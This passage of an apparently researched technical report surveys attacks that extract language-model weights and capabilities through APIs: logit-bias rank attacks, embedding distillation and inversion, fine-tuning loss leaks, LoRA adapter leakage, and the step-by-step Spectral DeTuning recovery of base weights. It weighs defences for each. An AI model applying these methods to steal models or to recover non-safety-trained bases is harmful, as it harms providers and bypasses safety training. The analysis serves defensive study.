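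Finlayson and colleagues also found that the attack takes fewer requests after the first success. Once somebody knows the slice in which a model's responses lie, they can calculate all the logits in a response from about h of them. For a model with 4,096 hidden numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full response then takes about 800 requests instead of 25,000. The attacker can publish the slice for others to use, so a limit on each account's requests protects less than it seems to.

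### Why the attack stops at one layer

In LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model's parameters. The attacker learns them only up to G. The attack works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, so the attacker can factor Q into W and H. The layers below apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs don't lie in a linear subspace that reveals their weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers.

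*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that recovering weights below the last layer from outputs may be impossible with any technique, because different weights there can give identical outputs. In the paper's toy network, a layer of 32 units below the last one receives 64 hidden numbers, but these inputs vary in only 8 of the 64 possible directions. Of the layer's 2,048 input weights, 1,792 respond only to the other 56 directions, so they never affect the output and could have any value. An attacker also can't determine the number of units, because adding two units that cancel each other leaves every output unchanged.

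The figure of 1,792 depends on Khilar's choice of 8 directions. If the inputs had varied in all 64, none of those weights would have been free. The example therefore proves that recovery below the last layer can be impossible, but Khilar leaves open whether it is impossible for a real transformer. When he wrote in June 2026, nobody had extended the attack past one layer.

Khilar did find that the responses reveal something about the layer below. In the toy network they span 40 dimensions, so the original attack would report a hidden size of 40. But they lie on a curved surface within that space, and he estimated the surface's dimension as 7 or 8 by studying small patches of it. An attacker could use this method to learn that a model has a narrow nonlinear layer near its end, without learning the layer's weights.

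### Log-probabilities as a signature

The ellipsoid that makes the attack hard to complete can also identify a model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, checked whether a full list of log-probabilities lies on a given model's ellipsoid. They ran this test on responses from four open models, after adjusting each response to fit the other models' slices so that the slice alone couldn't identify the source. Each response was closest to its true source's ellipsoid, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2, an open model, from a version saved slightly earlier in its training.

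A forger who has run the cheap attack could fake a response that fits a model's slice. With any known method, faking one that fits the ellipsoid requires finding the ellipsoid first. The number of responses needed to find it grows with the square of the hidden size. For babbage-002, this takes 1.18 million responses and costs $1,056, compared with $12 for the less complete recovery of W. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the responses would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4-turbo prices. They estimate that fitting the larger model's ellipsoid would then take thousands of years on their 64 processors, but they extrapolated this from tests on 256 dimensions or fewer and ask readers not to take it too literally.

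They suggest that a provider could share its ellipsoid with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful response and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the log-probabilities. But a cheat could assemble a false conversation from genuine log-probabilities collected earlier, and forgery is much easier than cryptographers would accept. Checking a response also requires the output projection matrix, so the provider would have to trust the third party with its last layer.

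### Closing the leak

Removing logit bias is the simplest remedy, and it works against every method described here that reads logits exactly. Without bias, a caller sees perhaps 20 log-probabilities per prompt. Even if the caller guesses W arbitrarily, it can nearly always find a hidden state that reproduces those 20 values, because the true hidden state is unknown and there are 4,096 numbers to adjust. The responses therefore don't rule out wrong guesses, and the attacker can't even count the dimensions. The same limit hinders the privacy attack in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), which reconstructs hidden prompts from log-probabilities and needs h + 1 of them at each position.

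Customers would miss logit bias, though, because they use it to ban words, keep output in a required format and imitate fine-tuning. A milder remedy is to allow bias or log-probabilities in a request, but not both. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI made a similar change and stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Honest customers lose very little, and the attacker has to use the bias-only methods, which need about 15 times as many requests.

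Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. They say this would still prevent the attack, but it does so only if the server computes log-probabilities before removing the blocked tokens. If the server removes them first, blocking the third token in the toy model raises the first token's log-probability from −0.41 to −0.31, which again reveals the third token's probability. A block-list without log-probabilities reveals only the order of the tokens, since blocking the most likely token makes the model produce the next most likely one.

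Adding noise to the logits is a poor defense. Khilar added random noise to the logits of a toy model with 64 hidden numbers and still recovered the hidden size exactly, even when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.00003 at a noise level of 0.001 to 0.036 at a level of 1. Noise large enough to protect W would therefore also spoil the log-probabilities for customers. If the server draws fresh noise for every request, an attacker can also average it out.

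Rounding has a similar problem. Rounding to two decimal places typically changes a value by about 0.003. If these changes behave like random noise, Khilar's figures imply an error of only about 0.0001 in the toy model's weights.

Limits on the number of requests are hard to design. Carlini and colleagues consider capping the number of biased requests per prompt so that a caller could never collect h logits. But the provider can't base the cap on the model's true hidden size without revealing it, and it would have to track requests across all accounts, because an attacker can open several. A provider can instead add small random components to the last layer, which makes the model look wider than it is without changing its predictions much. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

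### Fewer values, and what they do for a distiller

A provider that has dealt with logit bias still has to decide how many log-probabilities to return. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much remains unknown when an API returns only the top K values. This depends on whether those values are true log-probabilities or only relative scores. If the API returns only the toy model's top two scores, 2 and 1, the third token's score could be anything up to 1, so its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21. The caller can calculate the third probability exactly if the API returns the top two probabilities, 0.67 and 0.24, because subtracting them from 1 gives 0.09.

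With a large vocabulary, the subtraction gives only the total probability of the unlisted tokens. Nie and colleagues measured this in a small maths model based on Qwen3-0.6B. With 20 true log-probabilities, the probabilities of the unlisted tokens totalled 0.176 on average, and two distributions that fit the same response could differ by about that much. With 20 relative scores the possible difference was 0.908, and with 100 it was still 0.809. These larger figures allow for the extreme case in which every unlisted token is as likely as the last listed one, so the real uncertainty is smaller. Returning relative scores would hide more than shortening the list does, but it would also hide the actual probabilities, which most customers want.

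Nie and colleagues then tested how well a student could learn from each kind of output. They trained the teacher on school-level maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and started the student from the same base model. A student trained on the top scores for the maths prompts gained 12% of the teacher's improvement, one trained on all the logits gained 56%, and one trained on the teacher's written solutions gained 96%. By one measure, the student trained on all the logits matched the teacher's probabilities on the prompts almost perfectly, yet it still didn't gain the teacher's whole ability.

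The result suggests that a provider who releases text has already released most of what a distiller wants. But it doesn't measure how much log-probabilities would add to that text, because the students trained on scores were given them only for the prompts, not for the teacher's solutions. The models were also very small.

### What the main APIs offered in late 2026

The newest models return fewer log-probabilities than older ones. OpenAI warns in its API reference that supported options vary by model, particularly among reasoning models. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's forum, say that OpenAI has disallowed log-probabilities during reasoning since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The rule still applies to GPT-6. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user switched reasoning off and got 20 log-probabilities per position from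 GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. In 2025, Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models.

Google began offering log-probabilities for Gemini, but within about a year users reported that they were unavailable for some newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI platform. A developer later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that they had suddenly stopped working for two preview models. By August 2026 another user, J_Kvt, could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from two newer models, and asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision.

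The evidence about Anthropic is older. In October 2025 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider offering log-probabilities, which implies that Anthropic offered none. They seem to have overlooked Google's announcement three months earlier.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None, because it always reasons | OpenAI's guide |
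| GPT-6 Luna | None while reasoning is on | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Up to 20 per position | User test |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen token and top alternatives | User report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | User report |
| Claude models | None as of October 2025 | Finlayson and colleagues |
| Open-weight models on the caller's own machine | All | The caller has the weights |

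Besides compatibility, OpenAI has a security reason for its rule, which is to keep the model's reasoning hidden. In the earlier example of a model with two lines of reasoning, a caller who sees only answers can't tell which line the model took, but a single log-probability would reveal it.

### The case for release

Customers mostly want log-probabilities as a measure of confidence. For example, a company that uses a model to detect spam sees the same "yes" whether the model gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. With the log-probability, the company can send the doubtful messages to a person. The developer whose Gemini requests stopped working had apparently built a classifier of this kind, and requested the top five candidates at each position.

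A token's probability can differ from the probability that the answer is right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct, and a customer has to check this on its own task. Log-probabilities make the check possible. They are probably less useful for a model that reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens would have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong.

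Researchers also use log-probabilities to evaluate models. On a multiple-choice question, one request can give the probabilities of A, B, C and D. These can show progress that a count of correct answers misses. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40% while a wrong one stays ahead at 45%, the model still gets the question wrong, but it has improved. OpenAI once let callers see the log-probabilities of text they supplied, which is useful for testing how well a model predicts a document, but it has since removed that option.

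Log-probabilities can reveal changes that a provider doesn't announce. Finlayson and colleagues explain how a customer with full responses could tell these changes apart. If the logits change but still lie in the same slice, the last layer is the same, so the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the slice has moved, the provider has changed the last layer, as it would by fine-tuning the whole model. The same test could expose a company that secretly sells an open model in breach of its licence, though the company could evade it by fine-tuning the model slightly.

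They conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm, since knowing the hidden size doesn't help a competitor build a better model. But their tests need full responses, which the remedies above are meant to stop callers from collecting. A customer who gets only 20 log-probabilities can still save the values for a fixed set of prompts and compare them every week. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different values for identical requests, so the customer would need several readings to learn how much the values normally vary. A larger shift would show that something had changed, but not whether the provider had edited a hidden prompt or replaced the model.

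## What do embeddings reveal?

A model computes log-probabilities in its last step, and embeddings come from the hidden states produced one step earlier. Customers mostly use embeddings for search. They embed each document once and store the vectors, then embed each query and look for documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

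An embedding can carry far more information than a token. The larger of the two embedding models in OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* returns 3,072 numbers per text by default. If each number has 16 meaningful bits, one embedding can carry about 49,000 bits, compared with 16.6 for a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. An embedding endpoint also has no sampler, so a caller doesn't need to repeat requests to average out randomness from sampling.

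### From hidden states to one vector

*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Google's current embedding model. A transformer computes one hidden state for each token of the input. The model averages these hidden states (mean pooling) and multiplies the average by a projection matrix to get a vector of up to 3,072 numbers. According to its *Embeddings FAQ*, OpenAI normalises each embedding by scaling it to length one. Both companies let callers request a shorter vector.

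Pooling hides the individual hidden states. For example, two tokens with hidden states (1, 3) and (3, 1) have the same average as two tokens that both have (2, 2). But averaging alone is a weak safeguard in a model that reads from left to right, as most chat models do, because adding a token at the end leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged. If the first token's hidden state is the number 2 and the second token's is 4, the endpoint returns 2 for the first token alone and 3 for both, so the caller can calculate the second hidden state as 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. This doesn't work on Gemini Embedding 2, where a new token changes all the hidden states because attention runs in both directions.

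The projection mixes the numbers in the average in a way the caller doesn't know. Normalisation removes the vector's length, so (3, 4, 12) and (6, 8, 24) both become (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). Truncation keeps only the first few numbers, which OpenAI then rescales to length 1. Truncating (3, 4, 12) to two numbers would give (0.6, 0.8), whatever the third number was. Search still works on truncated vectors because developers train these models to put the most useful information in the first numbers.

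An embedding's length can differ from the model's hidden size. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model from Google that projects hidden states of 512 numbers up to 768. Even after projection and normalisation, the vectors have at most 512 independent directions, so a caller could find the hidden size with the rank argument from the attack on log-probabilities. If projection or truncation makes the vectors shorter than the hidden state, the caller learns only a lower limit on the hidden size.

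### Training a copy on the vectors

A distiller can embed many texts through the API and train a student model to produce the same vectors. The loss is typically the squared distance between the student's vector and the original. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly in this way, on vectors from Gemini Embedding 2. *LEAF* (Vujanic and Rückstieß, 2025) used only the distance between vectors as the loss. Its student, with 23 million parameters, kept 96.1% of the 109-million-parameter teacher's score on BEIR, a collection of search tests. Training took at most 100 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. The teacher was an open model, but the method needs only texts and their vectors, and an API also returns those vectors.

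In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They trained each copy on about 8.7 million passages and queries from MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches. The API calls cost an estimated $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. Training a BERT large model, an older open design with 340 million parameters, took 268 hours on one rented processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300 in total.

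The scores below are nDCG@10, which rates the relevance and order of the first ten search results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search test | OpenAI original | Copy | Cohere original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages like those used in training | 71.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| 17 other collections from BEIR | 52.5 | 46.7 | 52.8 | 47.1 |

On unfamiliar collections, both copies kept about 89% of the original's score. The Cohere copy did better, scoring 51.9, when it embedded only the queries and Cohere's own model embedded the documents. A customer could therefore pay once to embed its documents, then use a copy for every query.

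A limit on requests would have to be very strict to prevent copying. A smaller copy of Cohere's model, trained on only 100,000 pairs (about a dollar's worth of API calls), scored 67.5 on the web passages, while the equivalent copy of OpenAI's model scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because, like the copy, it started from BERT.

These 2024 results concern a product that is still current. OpenAI's product page for *text-embedding-3-large* describes it as the company's most capable embedding model and lists the same price of $0.13 per million tokens. The copies are evidence of distillation, not parameter recovery.

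### Linear identifiability

A model's output probabilities already determine a great deal about its hidden states. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Take two models with hidden states of h numbers, g(p) and g′(p), and suppose that they give every token the same probability after every prompt. Under one further condition, their hidden states are equal up to a linear map:

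g′(p) = A · g(p)

Here A is an invertible h × h matrix that is the same for every prompt. The further condition, called diversity, applies to both models' output projection matrices, W and W′. Each matrix must have h pairs of tokens for which the differences between the two tokens' rows are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a linear combination of the others.

The proof is short. Let w_i be the row of W for token i. The two models give the same ratio between the probabilities of tokens i and j. Taking the logarithm of that ratio cancels the softmax total and leaves:

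(w_i − w_j) · g(p) = (w′_i − w′_j) · g′(p)

Together, the equations for all h pairs give L · g(p) = L′ · g′(p), where the rows of the matrices L and L′ are the differences. Diversity makes both matrices invertible, so g′(p) = A · g(p) with A = L′⁻¹ · L.

Diversity requires at least h + 1 tokens, and language models usually have many more. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a weaker result that holds even when diversity fails. This result applies to the parts of the hidden states that affect the output, and it also covers models with different hidden sizes.

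The previous section showed that an invertible change to the hidden states, with a matching change to W, leaves the logits the same. The theorem proves that no other change to the hidden states and W keeps the outputs identical, except adding the same vector to every row of W, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

However, the outputs have to match exactly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose probabilities become arbitrarily close while their hidden states remain far from any linear match. They also found large differences between the hidden states of trained image classifiers that performed similarly well. Roeder and colleagues had found that hidden states came closer to a linear match as networks and datasets grew, so the mismatch may be smaller in large models. But a distilled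 copy with nearly the same outputs as the original could still have very different hidden states.

### Hidden states and log-probabilities together

The matrix A prevents a caller who has every log-probability from learning W. An endpoint that returned the hidden states would remove this protection. The argument below is a derivation, not a reported attack.

Suppose an API returned two things from the same model for n prompts: the unpooled hidden state just before the last layer, and the log-probabilities of all l tokens. Put the hidden states in the columns of a matrix H and the log-probabilities in the columns of a matrix Y. Subtracting one reference token's row from every row of Y turns the entries into differences between logits. If D is the result, w_r is the reference token's row of W, and **1** is a column of l ones, then:

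D = (W − **1** · w_r) · H

If the hidden states span all h dimensions, which takes at least h prompts, least squares gives:

W − **1** · w_r = D · Hᵀ · (H · Hᵀ)⁻¹

The caller knows everything on the right-hand side, so it learns W up to a single row vector, w_r, added to every row. Log-probabilities can't reveal that vector, because adding a vector c to every row of W shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount, c · g(p), and the softmax cancels the shift.

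In the earlier toy model, a caller who sees only log-probabilities can't distinguish W = (2, 1, 0) from W = (4, 2, 0) with the hidden state halved. If the API also returns the hidden state, the caller can rule out the second matrix, leaving only the first and shifted versions of it, such as (3, 2, 1).

The table applies this to LLaMA 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers.

| What the API releases | Unknown numbers in W |
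|---|---|
| Hidden states | All 131 million |
| All log-probabilities | Up to 16.8 million |
| Both | 4,096 |

A caller who can see the hidden states could also recover W from a short list of log-probabilities, so removing logit bias protects W only while the hidden states are secret. If a token appears in the top 20 together with the reference token on h suitable prompts, the caller has enough equations to solve for that token's row. Even sampled text would eventually reveal W, because the caller could estimate it from the hidden states and sampled tokens by standard logistic regression.

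A provider has to judge its policy on all endpoints together, because a caller can combine their results. Hidden states from the embedding endpoint alone reveal nothing about LLaMA 7B's last layer, and the log-probability endpoint alone leaves millions of numbers unknown. When a caller uses both, two settings of the weights stay indistinguishable only if they give the same results on both endpoints.

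OpenAI and Google both sell embeddings under separate model names. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* lists gemini-embedding-2 under its own model code, with vectors of 128 to 3,072 dimensions, and Google's *Embeddings* says the older gemini-embedding-001 remains available for text. Shanbhogue and colleagues started Gemini Embedding 2 from Gemini's weights, but then trained it further, added a new projection and averaged the weights from several training runs. Its vectors are therefore not the hidden states of a Gemini chat model, and the least-squares calculation doesn't apply to them. OpenAI publishes less about its models' design, but its embedding models don't generate text, so callers have no log-probabilities from the same model to combine with the vectors. The danger would arise if a provider let callers read a chat model's hidden states.

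### Recovering the input text

Embeddings can also expose the text a customer submitted. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Longer documents may be harder to recover.

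This is a privacy problem, separate from the secrecy of the weights. When a customer's stored vectors leak, the attacker learns the customer's text, not the provider's parameters. An endpoint could satisfy a strict policy on weights and still expose customers in this way.

### Defences and search quality

The provider could protect W by multiplying every hidden state by the same secret rotation matrix R before releasing it. The rotation preserves all the angles between vectors, so searches return the same results. The least-squares calculation then gives W only up to R, which has about 8.4 million unknown numbers for LLaMA 7B. But the rotation doesn't prevent distillation, because a student model can learn the rotated vectors just as easily.

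Truncation doesn't prevent distillation either. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 on truncated vectors from its teacher, and Vujanic and Rückstieß found that their student models' vectors still worked when shortened or stored at low precision, if the teacher's did. Shorter vectors also reduce search quality somewhat, so customers would get worse results from a defence that barely hinders someone copying the model.

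Random noise has a similar drawback. Suppose a provider adds a random vector of length one, the same length as the embedding, to every 3,072-number embedding. Before any rescaling, this typically changes the similarity between a query and a document by about 0.03, enough to reorder documents with close scores. A student trained on millions of noisy vectors can average out much of the noise, but a customer has only one vector for each document.

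Limits on requests would also affect honest customers. A company that indexes a million documents receives a million training pairs through ordinary use, ten times as many as it took to train the small copy of Cohere's model. Tamber and colleagues instead advise providers to start from a model that outsiders can't guess and to reveal less about it. They note that Cohere had published its tokenizer, which suggested that its model was based on BERT, and embeddings of MS MARCO, which a copier could use without paying for any API calls. These steps needn't reduce search quality, but they make copying harder without preventing it.

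Providers can also put a watermark in their vectors, a hidden pattern that a copied model inherits and the provider can later detect. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) explains that watermarks triggered by particular words are vulnerable to paraphrasing, so newer designs tie the pattern to the text's meaning. A watermark may help prove that somebody copied a model, but it doesn't prevent the copying.

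The provider could run the search itself and return only documents or similarity scores. A student model can still learn from the scores, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a way to train on them without the teacher's vectors. But the gain can be small. In one set of experiments in *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026), training on scores closed only a fifth of the gap between student and teacher. Those students were already trained embedding models, so the result isn't directly comparable with copying from vectors.

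Returning documents without scores reveals less, but Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) could still identify which of several known embedding models a search system used in *Embedding Inference Attack*. Withholding scores and vectors needn't make search worse, but customers would have to give the provider their documents and couldn't use the vectors for other purposes, such as grouping similar texts.

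## What do fine-tuned variants reveal?

For the outputs discussed so far, a caller can change the prompt and the sampling settings but not the weights. Fine-tuning also lets a customer change the weights, and it gives the provider four more things to release or withhold.

| Release | What the customer receives | Can the customer run the variant alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The variant's outputs | No |
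| Training metrics | Figures such as the loss at each training step | No |
| Adapter | The weights that fine-tuning added | Only with a copy of the base model |
| Merged weights | All the variant's weights, with the adapter added in | Yes |

OpenAI sells hosted access and keeps the weights. Its reference page for training jobs, *Fine Tuning*, lists operations to create, pause, resume, cancel and retrieve a job and to list its events, but none that returns an adapter or merged weights. Hosted access is also shrinking. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026, and on July 2 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to train new variants on January 6, 2027, eight days before OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with all their variants.

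*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google and Amazon also sold fine-tuning as a service in early 2025. Customers who fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines can have all four releases, because the base weights aren't secret.

### Training losses as log-probabilities

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a training example with a prompt p and an output of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the usual loss is:

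loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | p, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over all n tokens

The loss is minus the average log-probability of the output's tokens. If an output has two tokens, with log-probabilities of −0.41 and −1.41, the loss is 0.91. If the output is a single token, the loss is that token's log-probability with the sign changed.

Training normally computes the loss on an example before it adjusts the weights, so the first loss in a job comes from the unmodified base model. A provider that reports this loss therefore gives the customer the base model's log-probability for text the customer chose, even if its main API no longer offers log-probabilities.

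Labunets and colleagues found that an attacker could use the losses reported by Google's Gemini fine-tuning API in place of log-probabilities. The losses tracked the model's average log-probabilities almost perfectly for long outputs and more noisily for short ones. Google responded in April 2025 by restricting the training settings customers could choose, partly to stop them from matching a reported loss to a single example.

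They describe the conflict between usefulness and security as fundamental, because developers need detailed metrics to train a model well. This may be too pessimistic for the loss. A developer checking whether training is working mostly needs the trend, which an average over many examples shows, although the developer can't spot individual bad examples from an average.

Extracting the weights from the loss is very slow. To find a hidden size of 4,096, the last-layer attack of Carlini and colleagues would need the values of more than 4,096 tokens after each of more than 4,096 prompts. At one value per training example, that takes about 17 million examples. Losses are more useful for finding the probabilities of a few chosen texts.

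### Adapters and the hidden base

LoRA, the method behind many adapters, adds the product of two thin matrices to each original weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter's rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, W has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 131,072. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the variant starts out identical to the base.

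*LoRA and Privacy* (2026) writes out one training step for this setup. Let G be the gradient of the loss at W, a matrix that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each entry of W. A change in B affects the model only after multiplication by A, so the chain rule gives G · Aᵀ as the gradient for B. Since B starts at zero, a first step of size η produces:

B₁ = −η · G · Aᵀ

A stays the same in this step, because its gradient is Bᵀ · G and B is still zero. (Many implementations multiply BA by a fixed scale s. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) notes that the gradient for B is then s times as large.) A customer who downloads the adapter after one such step and knows η can calculate G · Aᵀ. The base's weights affect G, so the adapter contains information about them.

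This information can go beyond what the base's outputs reveal. Suppose the base has two secret weights and multiplies its input first by v and then by w. A caller who sends 1 and gets 3 learns that w × v = 3. The weights could be 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or any other pair with the same product, and no query to the base can tell these pairs apart.

The customer now fine-tunes w on one example, with an input of 1, a target of 5 and half the squared error as the loss. The base model's error is 3 − 5 = −2, so the gradient for w is −2v. With A = 1 and η = 0.1, the first step sets B to 0.2v. If the downloaded B is 0.2, then v must be 1 and w must be 3. The adapter therefore reveals weights that a symmetry hides from callers who can only send prompts.

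A real adapter determines far less about its base. In the 4,096 × 4,096 example, G · Aᵀ has 65,536 numbers, which form 16 weighted sums of the 4,096 columns of G, so most of G remains unknown. Even knowing all of G wouldn't give the customer W, because G depends on the layer's inputs and on the errors passed back from later layers. Nearly all the base's weights affect these nonlinearly, so the customer would have to solve a huge system of equations, with no obvious way to do it.

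Customers also rarely download an adapter after a single step. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that after several small steps of plain gradient descent, the largest part of the change is still the full gradient compressed through the starting A. But developers often use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales every entry of the gradient. Adam's first step preserves little more than the signs of those entries.

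The adapter's size also limits how much it can reveal about W, the matrix it modifies. At 16 bits per number, the rank-16 adapter holds at most 2.1 million bits, compared with 268 million for W. A customer would need at least 128 such adapters to collect as many bits as W contains, and much of each adapter's content reflects the training data rather than the base model.

A provider couldn't hide this information by scrambling the two factors before release. Infinitely many pairs of factors give the same update (doubling B and halving A, for example, leaves BA unchanged), but *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts them all to a single standard form. It would be simpler for the provider not to release the adapter. The adapter can't be run without the base model, so a customer who lacks the base loses little if the adapter is withheld, and a distiller would gain almost nothing from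 having it.

An adapter can also expose the customer's training data, which matters if the customer shares the adapter. Han and colleagues could predict attributes of an adapter's training and its performance from its weights, without running the base model. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates the number of images used to fine-tune an image generator. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that an adapter can't expose more about its data than it can store, so a smaller adapter is safer to share in this respect.

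### Recovering a base from merged variants

A customer who receives merged weights has a working model, so the provider has suffered both losses for that variant. The provider might still hope to protect the base model. For example, a developer could publish only safety-trained variants and withhold the original, which has no safety training.

A single variant reveals most of the base model's weights approximately. According to *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026), the change from fine-tuning is typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the base weights. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with three of its variants, weight by weight, and also found only minor differences. But these small changes can have a large effect on behaviour, so an attacker may want to remove them exactly. If the provider also releases the adapter, the attacker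 can do this by subtracting it from the variant's weights, W = W′ − BA.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed how to do it without the adapters. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, needs the merged weights of several LoRA variants of the same base. Each variant's matrix is W plus a different change of rank r or less. The method looks for one shared matrix that leaves only low-rank differences, and it treats each layer separately:

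1. Average the variants' matrices to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each variant. Use singular value decomposition to keep only the r strongest directions of each difference, which gives an estimate of that variant's change.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its variant and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops improving.

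Suppose W is a 3 × 3 matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Three customers each add 3 to a different diagonal entry, so the variants' diagonals are (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Their average is (2, 2, 2). Subtracting it from the first variant leaves (2, −1, −1), and the method keeps only the largest entry, 2, because each customer's change has rank 1. Subtracting that 2 from the first variant gives (2, 1, 1). The other two variants become (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and the new average is about 1.33 in each position. The next two rounds bring the average to about 1.11 and then 1.04, approaching the true value of 1.

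Two variants wouldn't be enough here, because an attacker couldn't rule out a base with the diagonal (4, 4, 1), which also differs from each of the first two variants in only one entry. In exact arithmetic, three variants are enough for any rank r, provided their changes point in unrelated directions and the matrix has at least 3r rows and 3r columns. Real weights are rounded and real changes overlap, so Horwitz and colleagues needed more than three.

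They tested the method on a Vision Transformer (ViT) image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. They attacked Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error per weight, averaged over layers. A value of −16 means a typical weight is wrong by about 0.00000001.

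| Base model | Rank | Variants used | Error after plain averaging | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 64 | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 64 | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a standard measure of visual difference, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the base's by 0.009, while a typical variant's differed by 0.514. The method doesn't run the model or use training data, and it recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

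The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic, because strangers had made those adapters and shared them on a public website. Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral variants themselves, each on a random 80% of the same dataset. Variants that share a change make recovery harder, because the method can't separate a change common to all of them from the base. If all three customers in the example had added 3 to the first entry, the method would have recovered a 4 there. The overlap in training data may be one reason Mistral needed more variants, along with its higher rank.

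The attacker doesn't have to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two variants has a rank of at most the sum of their ranks, and comparing enough pairs reveals each variant's rank. The same comparison exposes a variant with a different base. When Horwitz and colleagues mixed in a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.4, its difference from each of the others had full rank. On the ViT, recovery was precise for ranks up to 16, but at rank 32 the error rose to −9.6 in one test and −4.8 in another.

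They knew of no defence and suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of variants. Training all the weights instead of an adapter might work, and they say recovery is probably hardest after such training. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) partly supports this. It finds that fine-tuning updates touch almost all directions of a matrix, so the differences no longer have low rank. But much of the size of these changes is in relatively few directions, so an attacker might still remove a good part of them. Either way, the customer would have a close copy of the base.

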